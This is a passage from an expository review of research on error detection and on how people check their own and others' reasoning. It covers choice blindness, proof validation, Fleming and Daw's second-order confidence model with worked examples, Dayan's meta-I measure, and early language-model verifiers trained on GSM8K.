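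Researchers in each field could also learn from the other. Many theories of error monitoring treated detection as all or nothing, so they could not explain how people give graded ratings of how likely they are to have been wrong. Based on the incentive experiment, Yeung and Summerfield propose that people have a continuous sense of confidence and apply a criterion to it when asked for a yes or no. Confidence researchers, meanwhile, had paid little attention to what confidence is for. Research on errors had already shown that people usually respond more slowly after a mistake, partly because a rare event is distracting, but most researchers also see the slowing as a way of avoiding further mistakes. In experiments that separated the two brain signals, people adjusted their behaviour only after errors that they noticed and that produced a Pe. People may therefore learn little from errors they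 correct without noticing. Yeung and Summerfield suggest that graded confidence could allow finer adjustments, such as paying more attention to feedback after a less certain answer.

### What the theories leave out

These theories describe decisions made at a single moment. Yeung and Summerfield use cycling along a winding lane as an example of what such theories miss. A cyclist makes hundreds of small adjustments to the handlebars and brakes, and there is no point at which the decision ends and the evaluation begins. Even a key press is not always a single event. The muscles of one finger sometimes twitch before another finger presses the key, and these partial errors also produce error signals in the brain. Decisions are also nested. Turning left at a fork completes the choice of direction but is only a provisional step towards the next village, and people treat equally large slips very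 differently depending on whether they spoil the overall task.

Yeung and Summerfield therefore suggest that confidence reflects how consistent the evidence is, which they call its precision, and that people track this precision while they gather the evidence. In the standard model, people add all the evidence into a single total and keep no record of how reliable it was. A jury, by contrast, gives more weight to telephone records than to a witness with something to gain. Consistency also affects how far an average can be trusted. Three pieces of evidence worth 4, 5 and 6 have the same average as three worth −5, 5 and 15, but there is much better reason to trust the first average.

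Precision is available at every moment, so it would apply to cycling as well as key presses. It would also offer another explanation for much of the evidence for post-decision processing. Inconsistent evidence leads to more errors and more changes of mind, so low precision at the time of a choice would predict later reversals without being caused by them. An experiment on judging the average colour or shape of several objects supported one part of the idea. People were slower when the objects varied more, which the standard model does not predict, and they gave less weight to outliers. But the experiment did not measure confidence, and Yeung and Summerfield call the proposal speculative.

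Writing a long mathematical solution is more like the cycle ride than the key press. The writer makes many small choices, some of which turn out to be mistakes only several lines later, and may notice a problem at any point. None of the experiments that Yeung and Summerfield review involves this kind of reasoning, so applying their account even to someone rereading their own proof goes beyond the evidence.

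This research concerns people's own decisions, so applying it to someone else's proof is a further extrapolation. Someone reading another person's proof has no half-prepared competing response. They also lack the signals from the movement itself and the state of the body that help people detect their own errors, according to a theory described in *Emotional enhancement of error detection*. In 2017, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed a model that covers judgements of other people's decisions as well as one's own.

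## How people judge other people's reasoning, 2003–2016

Seeing someone else make a mistake produces a brain signal much like the ERN, the dip in voltage that follows one's own mistake. In a 2004 experiment, sixteen people did a flanker task, pushing a joystick in the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five. Each then sat opposite an experimenter doing the same task and counted the experimenter's errors. The dip peaked 80 milliseconds after participants' own errors and 252 milliseconds after the experimenter's. A single source in the middle of the frontal lobes accounted for 97% of the scalp voltage pattern for participants' own errors and 92% for the experimenter's. That makes a shared origin plausible, though scalp recordings locate activity only roughly. By contrast, when people learn by watching someone else, the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, responds most to outcomes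 that are worse than expected, which is the reverse of the pattern for their own choices.

The recordings also suggest that the observers checked by solving each problem themselves and comparing answers. Before the experimenter moved, each observer's motor cortex had begun to prepare the correct response. The preparation kept growing if the experimenter responded correctly and faded if not. Muscle recordings from five more people showed no sign of this preparation in their hands. Checking this way works because each problem takes a fraction of a second to solve, and the observers' display even left out the distracting arrows. Someone reading a long argument usually has no answer ready to compare, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people check extended reasoning.

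### A reason to be strict with other people

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, offer a theory that predicts people will judge other people's arguments better than their own. They start from the observation that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit. Listeners can be misled, so they need to filter what they hear. They can consider how far to trust the speaker and whether the claim fits what they already believe. But a listener who rejected every unwelcome claim from a stranger would miss a lot of useful information. A speaker can avoid this problem by giving an argument that starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that it would be inconsistent to accept them and deny the conclusion. The listener can then judge the argument without having to trust the speaker.

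On this theory, reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments, and the two jobs call for different standards. Speakers want to convince people, so they should look for arguments on their own side. They don't need to work hard on their first argument, because a listener who finds it weak will usually say why, and they can then improve it. Listeners have more to lose from a bad argument, so they should be strict but still let good arguments change their minds.

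Some of the best evidence comes from groups working on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must pick only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get this kind of puzzle right alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that 80% did in groups.

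Mercier and Sperber report that, in transcripts of the discussions, most people changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. This suggests that they weren't simply following whoever seemed cleverest. Picking the right person to follow would also be hard, since general intelligence correlates with success on the task at only 0.33.

People do much worse on many other logic problems. Given "if p then q" and "not q", about 40% fail to conclude "not p". Mercier and Sperber attribute this to the artificial setting, in which nobody is trying to convince anyone. Some evidence supports this explanation, since people handle the same inference well when they need it to assess what someone has told them. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always blame poor reasoning on the setting.

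Training in science does not seem to remove the bias towards one's own ideas. *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier and Heintz, 2013) describes an experiment where physical scientists, psychologists and ministers of religion tried to discover a rule about sequences of numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The scientists rarely proposed tests they expected to count against their hypotheses, and fewer than 40% found the rule. The ministers seemed better at questioning theirs. However, the puzzle was outside the scientists' fields, so it may not show how they reason at work.

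The psychologist Jonathan Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), he says it also came to support reflective thinking and important decisions. The predicted difference between producing and evaluating arguments could be real whichever account of reasoning's evolution is right.

### Rejecting one's own argument

That difference is hard to test by comparing ordinary experiments, because the arguments people write are not the ones others evaluate. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by tricking people into evaluating their own arguments. They adapted choice blindness, a method in which researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether the person notices. In an earlier choice-blindness experiment, people often failed to notice that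 their answers to moral questions had been reversed, and went on to defend the opposite view.

In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online answered five short logic problems, choosing from five options and explaining each choice. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could keep their answer or change it. On the fourth problem, the reminder showed an answer they had not given, and their real answer and argument were attributed to the other participant. People who had answered correctly were told they had chosen a common wrong answer, and people who had answered incorrectly were told they had chosen the correct one.

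The second experiment, with 174 people, added an initial stage in which they gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds before the switch. The main results of both experiments cover only people who said afterwards that they had not noticed the switch.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
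| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |

People rejected more than half of the arguments they had thought good enough to write down a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject the bad ones. They had not been this selective while writing the arguments. In the second experiment, the same people changed 20% of their invalid intuitive answers and 24% of their valid ones while defending them. Since writing the arguments had already given them a second look at the problems, it is unlikely that they improved only because they were seeing the problems again.

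The improvement was modest, though. If we count rejecting an argument for an invalid answer as a hit, and rejecting one for a valid answer as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, up from roughly zero at the writing stage. These people still rejected about four in ten of their own good arguments.

Some of the extra strictness may be inertia, because people tend to keep an answer they believe is theirs. At the writing stage, keeping it meant accepting their own argument, but after the switch it meant rejecting that argument. Inertia would therefore increase rejections even if nobody read more carefully. It would not explain why people rejected more invalid arguments than valid ones, so that difference is more informative than the overall increase.

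Even that result does not show that people found the faulty steps in the arguments. After the switch, everyone saw one valid answer and one invalid answer, so they could do well just by working out which was right.

The experiment also doesn't show that people are stricter because an argument is someone else's, since the "other person" always disagreed with the answer that participants believed was their own. Trouche and colleagues suspect that disagreement makes people stricter, and that people are just as lax about a stranger's argument if they like its conclusion. They cite earlier research in which people who agreed with a conclusion were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

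### The people who noticed

About half of the participants said they had noticed the switch, so the main results leave them out. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a post also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that those who noticed tended to be the better solvers. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who had answered the switched problem correctly said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

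Trouche and colleagues argue that their count of people who noticed the change is, if anything, too high. Of those who said they had noticed, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which of the five problems had changed, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some may have claimed to notice only after reading a description of the trick. To check whether people were hiding their suspicions for fear of losing their pay, the researchers promised half of the second group that they would be paid whatever they said. This made no significant difference.

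These replies make it more likely that the people in the main results were fooled, but they don't address whether those people were unusually careless. Carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the results, since careless readers should have rejected good and bad arguments equally often. On most of the problems without a switch, the people who noticed the trick also rejected more arguments for invalid answers than for valid ones. But those arguments did come from someone else, so the experiment cannot show how the better solvers would have treated their own.

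In *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, Mata, Fiedler and colleagues (2013) had participants examine the same responses to reasoning problems, either with or without being told that the responses came from other people. Participants who believed that others were more prone to bias than they themselves were did better when the responses were attributed to other people, while those who did not believe this tended to do worse.

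The first group also solved the reasoning problems better, apparently because they thought more deliberately, and the benefit carried over to unrelated problems afterwards. If a low opinion of other people had only made participants quicker to object, without making them more accurate, they would not have improved in this way. So the source of an argument can matter even when the argument stays the same, but it does not improve everyone's checking.

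### Students reading proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight American undergraduates, all taking a course on how to write proofs, to check four short arguments by other students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The theorem is true, but Selden and Selden considered only one of the arguments a proof.

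One of the others began with n² = 3x, rewrote it as n × n = 3x, and concluded that 3 divides n. That last step relies on the theorem itself, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The problem is easier to see with 4 in place of 3, because if n is 2, then n × n is a multiple of 4 but n is not. Another argument started by writing n as 3m. Most of its algebra was fine, but it proved the converse, that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 3.

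The students made 32 judgements in total. After a first reading, 46% were correct, 25% were wrong and 28% were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this as no better than chance, which is a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite judgements were right. By the end of the interview, when students could no longer say they were unsure, 81% were correct. The interviewer, who taught their course, had asked questions that kept them thinking but had not told them which arguments were sound. One student first accepted the proof of the converse, then went back over it, paused for half a minute and decided that it was not a proof.

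Students mostly noticed small errors, such as a misused letter or a slip in the algebra, and missed structural problems. Only two of the eight students initially rejected the proof of the converse, and another called it the easiest to understand. Seven rejected it in the end, but only two correctly explained that it proved the converse. Those two were also the only students who had proved the theorem themselves.

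Solving the problem first may therefore help people find flaws in someone else's solution, but two students are too few to be sure, and they may just have been better at mathematics. Solving it first can also mislead people. One of the two students made a false start on her own proof, then wrongly thought she saw the same mistake in another student's argument.

According to Selden and Selden, proving a theorem takes more varied ideas than checking a proof, and the ideas have to come at the right time. Someone writing a proof often works from both ends towards the middle, while a reader usually goes from the first line to the last.

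### Mathematicians reading the same proofs

Selden and Selden assumed, without testing this, that mathematicians would agree about arguments as simple as the four in their study. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians check proofs and found that they used examples and informal reasoning as well as formal deduction. All eight agreed about only two of Selden and Selden's four arguments. One mathematician disagreed with the rest about another argument, and two disagreed with the rest about the remaining one.

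In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the four arguments and two new ones to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at a British university, and tracked their eyes with a camera as they read.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Undergraduates who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3, many errors | 12 | 9 |
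| Multiples of 3, judged a proof by Selden and Selden | 5 | 7 |
| Multiples of 3, unjustified last step | 7 | 14 |
| Multiples of 3, proves the converse | 12 | 7 |
| The integral of 1/x | 6 | 7 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 12 | 10 |

Inglis and Alcock consider the first, fourth and last arguments clearly mistaken. The mathematicians rejected all three every time. The undergraduates rejected them 48% of the time, not much more often than they rejected the argument that Selden and Selden call a proof (39%).

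Unusually, a larger share of undergraduates than of mathematicians rejected the argument with the unjustified last step, though the difference was not statistically significant. A plausible reason is that mathematicians know that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Since 3 is prime, this fact justifies the last step, so a reader who knows it may think the proof only skips an easy step. Without it, the conclusion looks unsupported.

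The mathematicians disagreed about mathematics as well as style. Several had doubts about the integral because the argument left unclear how the exponential function was defined and which results were being assumed. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw, or that mathematicians may not share a single standard for how much a proof can leave out.

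The undergraduates and mathematicians took about the same time overall but read differently. The undergraduates spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, they did this especially where the step from one line to the next depended on an unstated reason. They were probably looking for that reason, although eye movements cannot show what a reader is thinking.

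That argument depends on the claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. The calculations around the claim are all correct, so a reader who checks only those will miss the mistake.

People's own accounts of how they check were unreliable. Some of Weber's mathematicians said they skim a proof for its overall structure before reading the details. In the eye-tracking study, mathematicians spent an average of half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said she usually skims first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. Selden and Selden's students described careful, step-by-step checking but did not manage to do it. The proofs in both studies were short, however, and mathematicians may well skim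 longer ones.

### Why some flaws are easier to catch

People did best when they had something to compare the solution with. The observers in the flanker experiment had already prepared the right response. Members of a group working on the Wason task could compare rival answers, and so could the participants whose arguments Trouche and colleagues switched. The people who read proofs had only one argument, and its conclusion was true, so working out the answer themselves could not expose the flaw. In the same way, calculating 16/64 does not expose the error of a pupil who cancels the sixes, because the pupil's answer, 1/4, is correct.

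A true conclusion may also have made the undergraduates less careful. Trouche and colleagues think people check an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. If so, people should be worst at checking flawed proofs of true theorems. The proof studies did not test this, since none compared true theorems with false ones. Knowledge clearly matters too, because the mathematicians read proofs of the same true theorems as the undergraduates and caught every clear mistake.

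The undergraduates in the interviews also had someone asking them questions. "Where did that m come from anyhow?", a question a sceptical listener might ask, directed the student to the step that needed a reason. Groups working on the Wason task ask each other such questions, but a person checking a proof alone has to think of them.

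## A model of judging another's decision: Fleming and Daw, 2017

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose that people judge their own decisions with the same calculation they would use to judge someone else's. Someone who has just made a choice treats it as a clue to what they must have seen, much as an onlooker would. Fleming and Daw wanted a single account of confidence and error detection in one person, but they introduce it with a two-person example. That example is more useful for understanding how people check each other's work, because it shows how a competent checker can miss a solver's mistakes if the two tend to go wrong on the same decisions.

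### The actor and the rater

Suppose a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. One person, the actor, gets a noisy impression of the motion, x, which equals d on average but varies from trial to trial. The actor's answer, a, is "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise. Another person, the rater, watches the same dots and gets a separate noisy impression, y. The rater also learns the actor's answer, but not x, and has to say how likely the answer is to be correct.

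The noise levels σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the two impressions. An actor with a noise level of 1 is right 84% of the time, and one with a noise level of 0.5 is right 98% of the time.

The correlation ρ describes how far the two people share their noise. They usually agree even if ρ is zero, because both impressions follow the true direction. If ρ is high, they also tend to be misled on the same trials. Random fluctuations in the dots raise ρ because they affect everyone watching, while differences between people's eyes and brains lower it. Fleming and Daw expect ρ to be fairly low between two people and higher between a person's decision and their own later judgement of it.

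### Three nested models

In the first-order model, the judgement of a decision uses exactly the evidence that produced it, so y is the same as x. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the dots are moving right is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²)). This is above one half whenever x is positive, which is also when the person answers "right". The same holds for "left", so for either answer

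confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|/σ²))

which cannot fall below 0.5. Suppose the dots are moving left, the noise level is 1, and x happens to be 0.05. The person wrongly answers "right" and is 52% confident. Any evidence that made "left" seem more likely would have made them answer "left" in the first place. They can be unsure, but they can never think that they have probably made an error. People do report their own errors, so this model cannot be the whole explanation.

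The post-decisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice, as in the accounts that Yeung and Summerfield favoured. If x is 0.4, the person answers "right" with 69% confidence. If the next sample is −1.2, the total falls to −0.8 and confidence in "right" drops to 17%, so the person detects an error.

In the second-order model, the rater's evidence need not include the actor's. The rater has to work out what the actor probably saw from y and from the actor's answer. Fleming and Daw derive the resulting confidence, which can be written as

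confidence = L(a) / [L(a) + L(−a)]

L(d) = φ((y − d)/σ_y) × Φ(a × m/s)

m = d + ρ(σ_x/σ_y)(y − d)

s = σ_x√(1 − ρ²)

φ(u) is the height of a standard bell curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u. L(d) measures how well a direction d explains everything the rater knows. Its first factor measures how well d explains the rater's own impression. Its second factor is the chance that the actor would give the answer a if the direction were d. In that factor, m and s are the average and spread of the actor's likely impressions, given y.

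The simpler models are special cases of this one. If ρ is 1 and the noise levels are equal, y equals x, which gives the first-order model. In the post-decisional model, y already contains all the information in x, so the rater learns nothing more from the answer. This happens when ρσ_x equals σ_y, because d then cancels out of the formula for m.

### A worked example

Suppose both noise levels are 1, ρ is 0, and the actor has answered "right". The actor gives this answer 84% of the time when the dots are moving right and 16% when they are moving left, so the answer alone puts the odds that they are moving right at 5.3 to 1. The rater's own impression, y, multiplies these odds by e^(2y). If y is −0.5, the multiplier is 0.37 and the odds fall to 1.95 to 1, a confidence of 0.66.

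| Rater's evidence, y | Probability of "right" from y alone | Confidence in the actor's "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

With evidence of −0.5, a rater working alone would answer "left". They should still judge the actor to be probably correct, because this evidence is weaker than the answer of someone who is correct 84% of the time. An error becomes more likely than not when y falls below −0.83, so at −1.5 the rater concludes that the actor has probably made one. Fleming and Daw count any confidence below 0.5 as a detected error, but they note that people can raise or lower this threshold when the incentives change.

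The result also depends on how accurate the rater believes the actor is. If the rater believed that the actor's noise level was 0.5, which would make the actor right 98% of the time, the rater's confidence at −1.5 would be 0.68 instead of 0.21. The rater would then let the answer stand despite strong evidence against it.

### When the actor and rater share mistakes

The next table applies the formula to actors and raters who both have a noise level of 1. It shows how often the rater's own evidence favours the right answer when the actor is wrong, and how often that evidence is strong enough for the rater to detect the error.

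| Correlation, ρ | Errors where the rater's evidence favours the right answer | Errors detected | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 57% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 34% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the rater would judge the dots correctly 84% of the time if working alone. But as ρ rises, whatever misled the actor is more likely to mislead the rater too. At a correlation of 0.9, the rater needs only fairly weak contrary evidence to detect an error, 0.27 from zero instead of 0.83, because the answer of someone who sees almost the same thing adds little information. The rater still misses most errors, because it rarely sees any contrary evidence when the actor is wrong.

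Simulations by Fleming and Daw show the same pattern. The rater detects the most errors when σ_y is low, and when the noise levels are equal, detection disappears as ρ approaches 1. A much less noisy rater can still detect errors when the correlation is high. If ρ is 0.9 and the rater's noise level is 0.5 instead of 1, the rater's evidence favours the right answer in 86% of the actor's errors instead of 27%. The shared noise still pushes the rater's evidence in the wrong direction, but only half as far.

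These figures assume that the rater knows ρ. If ρ is 0.9 but the rater thinks it is zero, the rater will treat the actor's answer as an independent opinion, demand strong evidence before overruling it, and detect only about 1% of errors. Fleming and Daw point out more generally that wrong beliefs about the noise or the correlation can make people systematically overconfident or underconfident, even if their evidence is good. Similarly, two reviewers who trained together may be more reassured by their agreement than they should be.

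The model treats shared mistakes as shared random noise, which suits judgments about dots on a screen better than it suits misconceptions. Two pupils who both think they can cancel matching digits in a fraction will make the same mistake every time they simplify 13/36, but may make different mistakes in geometry. On fractions they would behave like an actor and rater with a correlation near 1, so a single value of ρ for all their schoolwork would hide how closely their mistakes match on fractions.

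### Learning from one's own choice

The same formula applies when the actor and rater are the same person. People may forget some of the evidence behind a choice, or different brain processes may make the choice and judge it. Either way, x and y can differ, and the choice becomes a clue to what the person saw.

Suppose both noise levels are 1, ρ is 0.6 and y is −0.5. Someone who rates their confidence before choosing will be 73% sure of "left". If they choose first, they will be 83% sure of their choice if it was "left" and 51% sure if it was "right". Fleming and Daw therefore predict that confidence will distinguish correct choices from incorrect ones better if people choose before they rate their confidence.

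In their simulations, choosing first also lowered confidence overall, but this prediction seems less secure. If people have accurate beliefs about the noise, their average confidence should match their accuracy. When x and y are equally noisy, guesses based on either are equally accurate, so average confidence should be the same whether people rate before or after choosing.

Fleming and Daw found some support in an experiment on anagrams published while they were revising their paper. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better when they rated it after deciding than before. Confidence was also lower overall when rated after deciding, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, Fleming and others used magnetic pulses to stimulate a brain area involved in planning movements.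 People became less confident in correct answers if the stimulation conflicted with their response, and more confident if it matched, although their accuracy did not change.

Later results are mixed. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two experiments in which people judged their decisions more accurately when they had information about their own action. Overall confidence fell only in the second experiment. But in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (2020), people rated decisions they had expressed with a response and decisions they had not, and responding did not make their judgements more accurate.

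The prediction is hard to test because experimenters cannot easily tell whether an unexpressed decision was right. *Confidence in action* (2021) describes a way around this, in which people either act or hold still depending on what they decide, so that holding still also reveals a decision.

### Judging better or worse than one performs

The second-order model also predicts that people can be better or worse at judging their decisions than at making them. Researchers often compare the two abilities using meta-d′, the sensitivity (d′) that an ideal first-order observer would need on the original task for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's does. On first-order accounts, meta-d′ cannot exceed the person's actual d′, because the judge has no evidence that the chooser lacked. In the second-order model, meta-d′ can exceed d′ if y is less noisy than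 x and their correlation is not too high.

In data pooled from four studies, Fleming and Daw found that many people had a higher meta-d′ than d′. Some researchers had attributed such results to estimation error. The results do not favour the second-order model over the post-decisional model, because evidence arriving after the decision would produce them in the post-decisional model too.

A clearer test would vary ρ, the correlation between the two samples of evidence. Fleming and Daw compare their model with an earlier model of memory, which also has two correlated samples, one for recalling something and one for rating confidence. In the memory model, a higher correlation makes confidence a better guide to accuracy, because recall and confidence then depend on nearly the same evidence. In Fleming and Daw's model, it makes confidence a worse guide, because people lose the independent evidence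 that would expose a mistake. The predictions differ because the rater in the memory model compares the second sample with fixed thresholds, while the rater in Fleming and Daw's model uses it to work out whether the action was right.

The second-order model is hard to refute without a way to measure ρ directly, because it can fit many patterns of confidence. Some psychologists think confidence is a noisy copy of the evidence behind the decision, while others think the two develop in parallel. Fleming and Daw can reproduce either by changing the noise levels and ρ, and they present this flexibility as a strength because it puts rival theories in one framework. They do not claim that people always use the second-order calculation.

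### Tests with real observers

The proposal implies that an observer with good enough evidence should be able to judge another person's decisions as well as that person can. Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012), in *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, had already shown that people can judge other people's decisions to some extent from movement alone. Thirteen observers watched videos of the hands of people answering a visual question by moving a marble into one of two holes, and rated how confident each person seemed. The observers' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but less well than the confidence ratings given by the people in the videos.

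Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, gave observers the evidence as well. They analysed data from 48 women, tested in pairs. One woman heard two tones, said which was higher, and privately rated her confidence from 1 to 4. The other watched her and guessed the rating. The researchers calculated how well the first woman's ratings and the observer's guesses each separated the first woman's right answers from her wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is chance.

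| Who gave the ratings | What they had to go on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The woman doing the task | Tones and her own experience of deciding | 0.60 |
| Her partner | Tones, behaviour and answer | 0.59 |
| Her partner | Behaviour and answer only | 0.53 |
| The woman herself, later | Silent video of her earlier session | 0.53 |

Observers who heard the tones did about as well as the women judging themselves, and a statistical test favoured no difference between them. People watching a silent video of themselves did no better than people watching a stranger without hearing the tones. Making the decision therefore seems to give people little private information about whether it was right, at least on this task.

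However, scores of 0.59 and 0.60 are not far above chance, so both groups were poor judges. The observers were also asked to guess their partner's confidence, not whether the answer was right. Those who heard the tones could have decided for themselves which was higher and compared their answer with their partner's, although they seem to have used their partner's speed as well. The partner's response time accounted for about 42% of the link between her confidence and the observer's guess.

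In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others* (2022), Bang, Moran and colleagues studied how people take another person's ability into account. Twenty-one people in a brain scanner watched moving dots and bet on their own answers or those of three other players, who were right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. Participants had to learn each player's ability from the results. They bet more often on easy trials and on better players. A model that combined difficulty with ability explained their bets better than one that used either alone. Both matter because even a good player can fail on a hard trial.

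These results fit the idea that raters need to estimate the actor's noise. But Bang and colleagues, who include both Fleming and Daw, conclude that people use distinct processes to judge themselves and others. Brain areas associated with understanding other minds were more active when participants judged other players, and one of these areas tracked confidence only on those trials.

Different brain areas could still perform the same calculation, because Fleming and Daw describe what a rater should compute without specifying how the brain does it. Participants in the experiment also never learned which answer the other player had given, which is a crucial part of Fleming and Daw's model. They were therefore predicting whether the player would be right without an answer to examine for errors.

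*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026) found that people attribute more confidence to others who answer quickly or correctly. Easier trials raised these estimates only when the agent was right. People's confidence in their own decisions often shows a similar pattern. This pattern is weak evidence for the second-order model over the other two, because Fleming and Daw showed that all three of their models can produce it.

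### Measuring what the rater knows

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes measuring a rater by how much their confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the actor is right. The measure, meta-I, is in bits:

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct, given confidence)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. It is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term of meta-I is the uncertainty that remains after the rater gives a rating, averaged over their ratings.

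Dayan gives the example of a person who judged which way a pattern was tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer was right. When the person was more confident, 415 of 420 answers were right, leaving 0.093 bits. When the person was less confident, 440 of 578 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. The average, weighted by number of trials, is about 0.499 bits, so the confidence ratings reduced the uncertainty by 0.094 bits.

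The same calculation applies to the rater whose errors matched the actor's to varying degrees. If the only ratings are "error" and "no error", the rater supplies about 0.19 bits when ρ is 0, but only 0.02 when ρ is 0.9.

Dayan replaces ρ with two separate sources of evidence for the rater, a blurred view of the evidence the actor used and new evidence about the true answer. Dayan simulated an actor who was right 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty. The ratings supplied 0.10 bits when the rater's new evidence was very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5. They supplied 0.62 bits, about 70% of the maximum, when Dayan cut the standard deviation to 0.5. The rater's view of the actor's evidence was equally blurred in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the new evidence, which the actor did not have.

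Meta-I also gives higher scores to raters who can make fine distinctions, such as between 80% and 90% confidence, which meta-d′ does not directly do. But it can be misleading when the actor is very good. If the actor is right 99% of the time, there are only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, so even a perfect rater will score poorly unless researchers divide by that maximum. The measure also ignores what the ratings mean. A rater who said "certainly right" about every error and "certainly wrong" about every correct answer would get a perfect score. Researchers could reverse the labels when analysing the data, but anyone relying on the ratings as advice would be badly misled.

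### From a choice to an argument

Fleming and Daw limited their model to choices between two options to keep the mathematics simple. They suggest extending it to memory and to choices based on value, but they don't suggest extending it to written reasoning. That extension would be difficult partly because a long solution contains many decisions. A rater could apply the formula to each step, but a step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake, and a rater who misunderstands one step is likely to misunderstand the next.

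Open-ended problems also have more than two possible answers. The dots task has only two, so if the actor and rater are both wrong, they must give the same answer. Two people who make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will usually get different results, so their agreement is better evidence that both are right. Agreement is much weaker evidence if they share a method that leads to one particular wrong answer.

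Confidence in the model also concerns only whether the answer is right, so by that standard the pupil who cancelled the sixes in 16/64 made no error. For the model to cover judgments of reasoning, d would have to represent whether the argument is sound, and the rater would need evidence of its soundness.

The argument itself is the most obvious source of such evidence, but Fleming and Daw's rater sees only the actor's answer. The blurred view of the actor's evidence in Dayan's version is closer to reading an argument, since someone's reasons can reveal that they had little to go on. Reading those reasons can also change what the reader thinks, because people often form an opinion from a proof as they read it. A persuasive mistake may then mislead the reader as it misled the writer, raising the correlation between them even if they would have made quite different mistakes working alone.

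## First tests of language models as checkers, 2021–2024

In 2021, large language models were poor at school mathematics, and one early mistake usually ruined the rest of a solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had one model write many solutions and trained another to pick the best. They expected this to work partly because they thought checking a solution was generally simpler than producing one. Other experiments over the next three years made that assumption look much less certain.

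### Trained verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve in two to eight steps each. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each new problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the researchers kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

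Choosing the best of several solutions is easier than judging a single one. Suppose a solver is right half the time and a verifier picks between two independent attempts. Both attempts are right 25% of the time, both are wrong 25% of the time, and exactly one is right in the other 50%. A verifier that picks the right one in 70% of those last cases raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but it may still be very poor at judging whether a single solution is correct.

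Some results suggest that the verifiers were not checking very deeply. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse cues. Accuracy also began to fall once the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, probably because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

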